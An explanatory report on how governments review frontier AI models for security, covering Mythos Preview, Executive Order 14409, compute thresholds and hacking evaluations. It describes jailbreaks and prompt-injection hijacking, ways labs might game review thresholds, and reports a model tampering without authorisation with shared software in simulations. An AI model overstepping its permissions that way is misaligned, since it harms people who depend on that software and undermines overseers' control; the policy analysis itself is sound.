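# Government security review of frontier AI models: how it works and what it asks of labs and officials

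## Why governments began to treat AI models as strategic infrastructure

In a government security review of frontier AI, officials examine how the most capable AI models could affect national security, usually before the public can use them. They test what a model can do in fields such as hacking and biology, check how well its protections hold, and advise on (or occasionally dictate) who gets to use it. In the United States, this review was small-scale and voluntary until 2026, when it grew into a White House programme. That growth was largely due to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April and declined to release to the public.

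### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. More capable models appear every few months, so a model that once needed special handling can look ordinary less than a year later.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, and can usually train away the developer's protections. The leading American labs mostly keep their best models' weights on their own servers or a cloud provider's and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview this way. Under the terms in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), approved organisations use the model through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and pay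 by the volume of text that goes in and out. They never receive the weights, and Anthropic can cut off their access.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. They are separable from the model, as Anthropic's June 2026 releases show. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Claude Fable 5, which is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those protections for Mythos 5.

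A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* recounts that Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within days of its release, and that Anthropic replied that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant. For a reviewer, this means that how dangerous a model is depends on whether its safeguards are working, and that much depends on how hard they are to bypass.

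### Three claims inside one word

Officials, companies and lobbyists all describe AI as infrastructure, but they use the word to make three different claims, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others. Some mean that essential services depend on the models. Some mean that attackers can use the models against essential services. Others mean that the models are national assets that a country has reason to withhold from others, who have reason to steal them.

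*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, collects evidence of American dependence on AI. The group wants the government to protect AI as a sector. Federal AI contracts rose by almost 150%, to $675 million, in the year to August 2023. In a 2024 survey by Ernst & Young, 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and banks have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade.

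Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the AI systems that catch card fraud or predict flight delays are not frontier models, and an official who consults a chatbot several times a week could presumably manage a week without one. The report's figures on programming are more relevant because programmers do rely on frontier models. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. But losing those tools would slow the writing of new software, while existing software would keep running. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports better evidence from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems. That figure counts important systems and not just users, though "third-party AI" includes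 much more than frontier models.

The claim about attacks holds even if nobody depends on AI. A water utility that has never bought an AI product is still exposed if someone else's model can find a flaw in its control software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects networks and infrastructure, made a similar distinction in earlier guidelines. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* lists the categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and deployment. Defenders can also do damage. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites reports that hasty patches for flaws found by AI caused outages in aviation and banking in late 2026.

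Americans for Responsible Innovation expects foreign adversaries to try to copy, degrade or distil the best models. Distilling means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic argued in its announcement of Mythos Preview that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". The same capability that makes a model dangerous in an attacker's hands can also make it an asset to a government. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

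These claims are worth separating because they call for different policies. If hospitals depend on a model, the government should want to keep it running. If the model is a weapon, the government may want to shut it down, or limit it to defenders until they have fixed their software. If it is an asset, the priority is guarding the weights and deciding which foreigners may use it. These aims conflict, since giving a powerful model to more organisations for defence creates more accounts that a thief could hijack, and shutting it down to stop attackers also cuts off the hospitals that depend on it.

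President Trump's main order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on two of the claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Dependence on the models plays little part in the order.

### Has any government designated a frontier model?

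Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The definition, which is codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), covers physical and virtual systems so important that their "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating for the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of the public.

The statutory definition of critical infrastructure includes virtual assets, so a model is not ruled out for being software. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), discussing the statute in general, explains that it measures criticality by the predicted consequences of losing an asset. For AI, this is almost entirely a test of how much the country depends on a model. A stolen model still works for its owner, so theft neither incapacitates nor destroys it. A model can also be dangerous in an attacker's hands even if losing it would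 hurt nobody.

No frontier model or lab has been publicly designated under this definition. The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (August 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to add it, and bases its case on a framework that CISA proposed after Congress asked for one in 2021. The framework requires that a sector's assets provide common functions, that disrupting them be debilitating, that existing rules fail to manage the sector's risks, and that the sector stand to gain from coordination. AI companies probably meet most of these conditions already. For the reasons above, it is doubtful whether disruption would be debilitating, but that could change quickly as agencies and banks hand more work to the models.

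Designation would bring federal help, often free, in the form of incident response, security software and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, and Bob Kolasky, formerly of CISA, told CyberScoop they expect frontier AI to be designated eventually. Hayden also expects agencies to fight over which would lead, as he saw happen during the attempt to create a sector for space systems. On 20 November 2026, while industry groups were still lobbying, Boguslaw reported opponents' view that designation would mainly increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. The worry has some basis, whatever the lobbyists intend, because information exchange between companies and federal agencies is one of the main things designation provides.

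A lab may well be treated as critical infrastructure without ever belonging to a seventeenth sector. Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security has had to keep a classified list of individual assets whose loss would be catastrophic, and a particular data centre could be on it without outsiders knowing. Being on such a list may not mean much, since an earlier, looser database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos. Under a programme called ANCHOR-CI, which the department launched in July 2026, CISA's director can also add a single company to an existing sector. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, has said it is moving away from broad sectors towards the "crown jewels" that adversaries are most likely to target.

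In 2024 Britain designated data centres, rather than AI models, as critical national infrastructure, which gave them the same status as water and energy, as the UK government's *Data centres* policy paper explains. When asked in a parliamentary question in January 2026 whether large-scale AI infrastructure was of strategic national importance, the minister responded by discussing data centres, in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026).

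Financial regulators have moved closer to overseeing AI companies themselves. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government announces first CTP designations*, 2026). Its first four designations, in July 2026, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. Oversight covers only those of their services that matter to the whole financial system (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*).

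The European Union has a similar regime. Its supervisors published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers in November 2025, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the procedure. The list has 19 firms, none of which deals purely in AI. In Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026), the official who directs the joint oversight says AI companies are interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria, but he gives no timetable.

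So the answer is no in the United States, Britain and the European Union as of early December 2026. Supervisors already oversee some of the cloud services that deliver frontier models, which is a partial substitute. Washington has also created its own legal category, the "covered frontier model" of Executive Order 14409, but a model qualifies based on its hacking ability, whether or not anyone depends on it.

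### From safety institutes to security testing

Government review of AI models began as a safety measure. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including outside testing before release. In October, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes that year. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release.

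Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre's work hardly changed. Its staff kept testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration told the centre to lead assessments of models that bear on national security.

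The administration had dropped the reporting duty and most of the language of safety, but it had kept the testers and assigned them to work on security. This is easy to miss in accounts that say the administration reversed itself in 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes the longer shift as one from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting AI from outside attack. Until the spring of 2026, the administration resisted a wider role for the government in deciding when a model is released.

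### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company wrote that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic was describing its own product, which is a reason to discount its claims somewhat. But other people could check them, and the maintainers had already patched the examples described in the announcement.

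The kind of harm involved surely helped persuade an administration that had been unmoved by earlier warnings about AI. Its reasons are known mostly from press reports and briefings, so some of this account is inference. People can worry about hackers in a hospital or a bank without accepting a theory about machines escaping human control, and the agencies that handle hackers already existed. In July a senior White House official told reporters that the new capabilities allowed people to discover vulnerabilities on a scale "that we have not seen before", according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

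Anthropic's restraint could also help only briefly. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described the concern that other models would soon be as capable and that their developers might be less cautious. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months.

A private company had also decided which organisations would get the tool first. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA, the agency responsible for helping utilities and hospitals defend themselves, did not get initial access, even though other agencies did. The same company was in open conflict with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March. A reasonable guess is that officials disliked relying on its goodwill.

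In early May the press reported that the White House was considering a British-style review of new models before release. At about the same time, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements. Anthropic also demonstrated Mythos live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee that month, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which participation remained voluntary on paper. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

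### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside Project Glasswing, a plan to give the model first to the people who maintain the world's most widely used software. They could then find and fix the worst flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, because volunteers with little money maintain much of the software that everyone else relies on. It promised a public report within 90 days and said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

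A head start helps only if people can fix flaws quickly, and that turned out to be the difficulty. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update of 22 May, reported more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities and said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. The next capable model could still exploit any flaw that defenders had found but not fixed.

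The first group of partners also included many technology companies but few organisations from what most people would call infrastructure. Anthropic addressed this on 2 June by adding about 150 organisations from industries including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose the partners itself, although it said the expansion followed work with the US government and others. The April announcement had suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work, but in October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its own programme for vetted security professionals.

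### Who does what

Several agencies share responsibility for reviewing models, and in the United States none is in charge of the whole process. The American entries below mostly follow the Congressional Research Service's account of the June order.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in reviewing models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements with five companies |
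| NSA | The Pentagon | Leads the classified benchmarking that identifies covered frontier models |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks, coordinates the 16 infrastructure sectors, helps states and utilities |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | The White House | Coordinates cyber policy and takes part in the benchmarking |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Leads the clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework for companies to disclose models |
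| Pentagon | Cabinet department | Secures its own systems, takes part in the benchmarking, and uses the models |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | British science and technology department | Tests advanced models for the British government |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is meant to keep companies and agencies from duplicating work by searching for the same flaws. Treasury runs it with Homeland Security and the Pentagon, and engineers from industry and government confirm, rank and fix the reported flaws. According to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, the EU AI Office, by contrast, can designate a model as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than about 10^25 computing operations to train it, or on other grounds. The label marks the model as a possible hazard,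 but does not mean the office has found that the public depends on it.

In Washington, responsibility for reviewing AI models has shifted towards the security agencies. CAISI has the longest experience, with more than 40 assessments by May 2026, but it has no permanent basis in law, and the June order did not give it the central role. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials wanted traditional national security bodies to do the work, and that days after the order they told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

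CISA gained duties while losing staff. It had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than when Trump took office, and his budget proposal would remove about 867 more positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, was asked at his confirmation hearing whether he would recommend a larger or smaller budget, and he said he would first have to see where the gaps were.

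## Deciding which models need review

Officials can't test every model closely, so they have to choose which ones to review. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA decides, based only on how well a model can hack. California and the European Union look first at how much computing went into training, and California also considers the developer's revenue. These rules cover different models, and each would miss some that ought to be reviewed.

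### What goes into a risk profile

A risk profile records what one model can do in dangerous fields, how well its safeguards hold, and who has access to it. Officials use thresholds to decide which models to profile because profiles are expensive, partly because testing capability and testing safeguards require opposite set-ups. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers compared a Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, with American models. They switched off the American models' outer filters to measure capability and used the public versions to measure safeguards.

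That profile has the most detail on cyber. In one test, ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. The safeguard results depended heavily on how the testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that simply had it build exploits. A reviewer who had tried only the malicious requests would have rated its safeguards fairly good.

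For biology, CAISI asked the models sensitive questions and recorded how often they answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models. But CAISI didn't score whether the answers were correct, so this is another finding about safeguards and doesn't show whether the model could help anyone make a pathogen. The report includes no tests for loss of control or for help with chemical weapons. It does include a test of hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take over a model working on someone's behalf. This is a different problem from loss of control, because a hijacked model is still obeying a person, though the wrong one.

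California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, gives a better idea of what belongs in the missing fields. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model has to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Information doesn't count if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. So for biology and chemistry, a reviewer has to measure how much the model helps people beyond what they could find in a library or with a search engine. That requires a comparison with people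 who don't have the model, which is much harder than scoring the model's answers to test questions.

Loss of control poses a different problem, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered without authorisation with software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A score for hacking ability wouldn't have revealed this tendency.

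Access, the last part of the profile, can differ between two products built on the same weights. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Fable 5 is public while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Each therefore needs its own profile.

### Counting operations

All of this requires a trained model and weeks of skilled work. But a developer knows a model's training compute, the number of additions and multiplications used to make it, before training starts. Biden's revoked order set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU AI Act uses 10^25, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). SB 53 also uses 10^26.

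A standard rule of thumb gives the number for any language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many large models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token, and the rule excludes the unused ones.

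A model with 10^12 active parameters and 3×10^13 training tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 3×10^13 = 1.8×10^26 operations to train, which is over both thresholds. A smaller model, with 10^11 active parameters and 1.5×10^13 tokens, needs 9×10^24 and is under both.

| Rule | What it measures | Line | Model at 1.8×10^26 | Model at 9×10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training compute | 10^26 | Over | Under |
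| California SB 53 | Training compute, including later modifications | 10^26 | Over | Under |
| SB 53, heavier duties | The same, plus the developer's yearly revenue | $500 million | Depends on the developer | Under |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 | Over | Under |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Classified | Unknown | Unknown |

The smaller model could still be a capable hacker. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer who trained the smaller model hard on those skills might make it better at hacking without intending to. Customers could also get better results by letting it work longer, and that computing doesn't count as training.

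The crudest way for a developer to build the larger model without the paperwork is to keep all 10^12 parameters but stop training after 1.6×10^13 tokens, which takes 9.6×10^25 operations. The model would be weaker because it would have seen only about half the text. The developer couldn't make up the loss with unlimited extra training, because SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But the developer could still use 4×10^24 operations before reaching the threshold, and De Mooy points out that these later steps can change what a model can do with little compute.

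Distillation is a bigger gap. SB 53 counts the computing used to train and modify a model, but doesn't mention the computing used for another model whose answers became training data. On a plain reading, a developer could train the 9×10^24 model on answers from the 1.8×10^26 one and stay well under the threshold.

A model can fall outside California's definition without its developer trying to avoid it. If a better training method halves the computing needed for a given level of ability, a new model can match one trained with 1.8×10^26 operations using only 9×10^25, which is below the threshold. Specialised biology models fall outside the definition however large they are, because SB 53 applies only to models with broad training data and general uses.

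The opposite error, reviewing models that don't need it, is less dangerous but wastes reviewers' time. A badly trained model can use 10^26 operations and still be weak, and as chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold. California has planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

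Compute does well on the first of those considerations, which is the best argument for keeping it. De Mooy would use it as a screen, follow it with capability tests, and have officials look again after major changes to a model. That seems right, because compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers officials should contact first, but they shouldn't rule out the rest on compute alone.

### Company size

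SB 53's revenue threshold applies to developers rather than models. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties under the law, but only a "large frontier developer" must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare small companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the law's findings that such companies might one day build dangerous models and that it might then need to pass further legislation.

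That day may be close. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released in June 2026, and put the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach about $420 million in 2027 and pass California's revenue threshold only in 2028. Yet investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. Revenue is a bad measure of an AI company's resources when so many run on investors' money, and a lab that gives its models away may have very little revenue.

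The words "together with its affiliates" prevent a developer from avoiding the threshold by moving its model into a shell company. The developer could still avoid it for a while by waiting to sell the model.

### The classified threshold

The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets no threshold for compute or revenue. It directs agencies to build classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA Director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, published by Mondaq, describes the Director's authority over the decision as final.

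On paper, this avoids the worst errors of a compute threshold, because it covers small models that are good at hacking and excludes huge ones that aren't. But it would not cover a model that was superb at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking, since the definition doesn't include biology, chemistry or loss of control. CAISI's voluntary agreements may catch such a model, but only if its developer has signed one.

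Because the threshold is secret, developers also can't work out in advance whether a model exceeds it, but the order lets them ask while the model is still in development. Whether the secrecy is justified is disputed, but it does make the threshold harder to game, because a lab can't train a model to score just below a number it doesn't know. A lab could still get some idea of the threshold by submitting several models and noting which ones the NSA designates. It could also lower its score by submitting an early version or giving the model too little time to work. The public tests of Mythos Preview show how much difference these last two tactics would make.

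### How good a hacker was Mythos?

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways UK AISI tested the model in April 2026. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

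The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks and couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

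AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. So a model that officials have already tested can become much better at hacking without a new release. Based on the account in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it appears that AISI's first results came from an early version and that Project Glasswing's partners had received the stronger one in April. If so, a threshold decision based on those first results would have applied to a version that nobody was going to use.

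Test results also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over the years. In February, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing roughly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that the test could barely measure them. Even with the tighter limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A threshold based on tests like these would need new tests within months.

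Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in June. It distinguished discovery (finding a flaw in software) from exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack), which most coverage had treated as one skill. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead.

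The evidence on discovery was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just begun to subsidise this kind of search through Project Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had reportedly already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's practical advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

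In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi says he doesn't think Mythos broke the trend, given its larger size, though he agrees that it reached a dangerous level. If he is right about the trend, that supports using compute thresholds, which are good at catching jumps that come from making models bigger.

The choice of test matters about as much as the choice of score when setting the classified threshold. A test of exploitation would have set Mythos Preview apart from all earlier models, while a test of discovery might not have. Even two tests that both require exploitation can rank models differently. In CAISI's July figures, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but on a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap small enough to be chance.

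Later models have made the old tests less useful. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on one set of end-to-end attacks that Epoch AI cites, modestly better than Mythos Preview's 29.2%. By August 2026, at least five models had taken over The Last Ones, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). Four were publicly released closed models, and the fifth was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

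### The open-weight exemption

On 4 August White House officials described their framework for the June order to the leading labs in a closed meeting. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption includes Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The exemption is therefore known only from anonymous sources, though several outlets have reported it.

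Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, adds that the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, a term labs and officials may interpret differently. It also says that open models could come under review later if their abilities improve sharply. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model available, the threshold rises whenever the best model improves. A model as dangerous as Mythos Preview could then avoid review because it was released a year later.

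The best argument for the exemption is that open models are behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released 4 months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as one released nearly 7 months earlier. Kimi K3 is stronger but also well short of the frontier. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it turned none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws into full control of the target program, the most serious result, while the leading models did so with 20 on average. If defenders get the best closed models first, they have some months to repair their software before an open model catches up.

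Open models are also useful. Organisations can run them without sending data to anyone, adapt them, and count on them not to change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" to play. A voluntary American review would accomplish little for Chinese models, since a lab like Moonshot is unlikely to volunteer. Once the weights are public, CAISI can test them without the developer's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2.

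By then nobody can do anything about the result. The developer of a closed model can still add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up those options. The safeguards on open-weight models are also often weak to begin with. UK AISI got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

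The lead is also short and has been shrinking. Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, compared with 4 to 7 months now. Counting 4 to 7 months from April 2026, an open model equal to Mythos Preview would be expected between August and November. AISI warns against such extrapolation because nobody knows whether open developers can reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Kimi K3 had not done so in July, but it did take over The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 attempts, about three months after UK AISI reported the first model to do so. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

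The exemption is therefore easier to defend for Chinese developers than for American ones. An American company planning an open release might well agree to a review, and a bad result could change what happens only in the weeks before the company publishes the weights. Misjudging a closed model is less risky. If officials have to choose, there is a good case for testing a strong American open model before a closed model of the same ability, but the reported framework does the reverse.

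Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both kinds. He has a commercial interest, since cheap open models compete with his company's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, on the other side, argues that open models improve security. He has a commercial interest too, since his company sells the chips that run them.

By November officials were more worried about American companies' use of Chinese models. The administration was considering making companies disclose that use but had stopped short of restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican committee chairmen in the House urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Those measures might reduce dependence on Chinese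 suppliers, but they wouldn't stop criminals from using weights they have downloaded.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that would restore testing. American labs would get antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security. In exchange, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, each only after it passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank wants many more open models than there are now, but would still put them through a review that the White House reportedly doesn't ask for.

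## Testing a model before release

CAISI and UK AISI get a closed model before release only if the developer agrees to hand it over. Their testers measure what the model can do, separately try to break its safeguards, and report to the lab in confidence. The lab then fixes what it can, and the testers try again.

### The agreement

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), so a lab could stop cooperating without breaking the law. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the labs in return for access.

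NIST (2026) gave its outside advisers a summary of the terms in March. CAISI gets early access, the results stay confidential, and the lab waives its terms of service. Testers need the waiver because their job includes jailbreaking the model, which could get an ordinary customer banned.

Confidentiality makes labs more willing to show testers their models' weaknesses, and it keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before the lab has fixed it. But it also means outsiders usually can't tell what CAISI found or whether the lab acted on it. Since 2025, CAISI has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models, whose developers have no such agreement with it.

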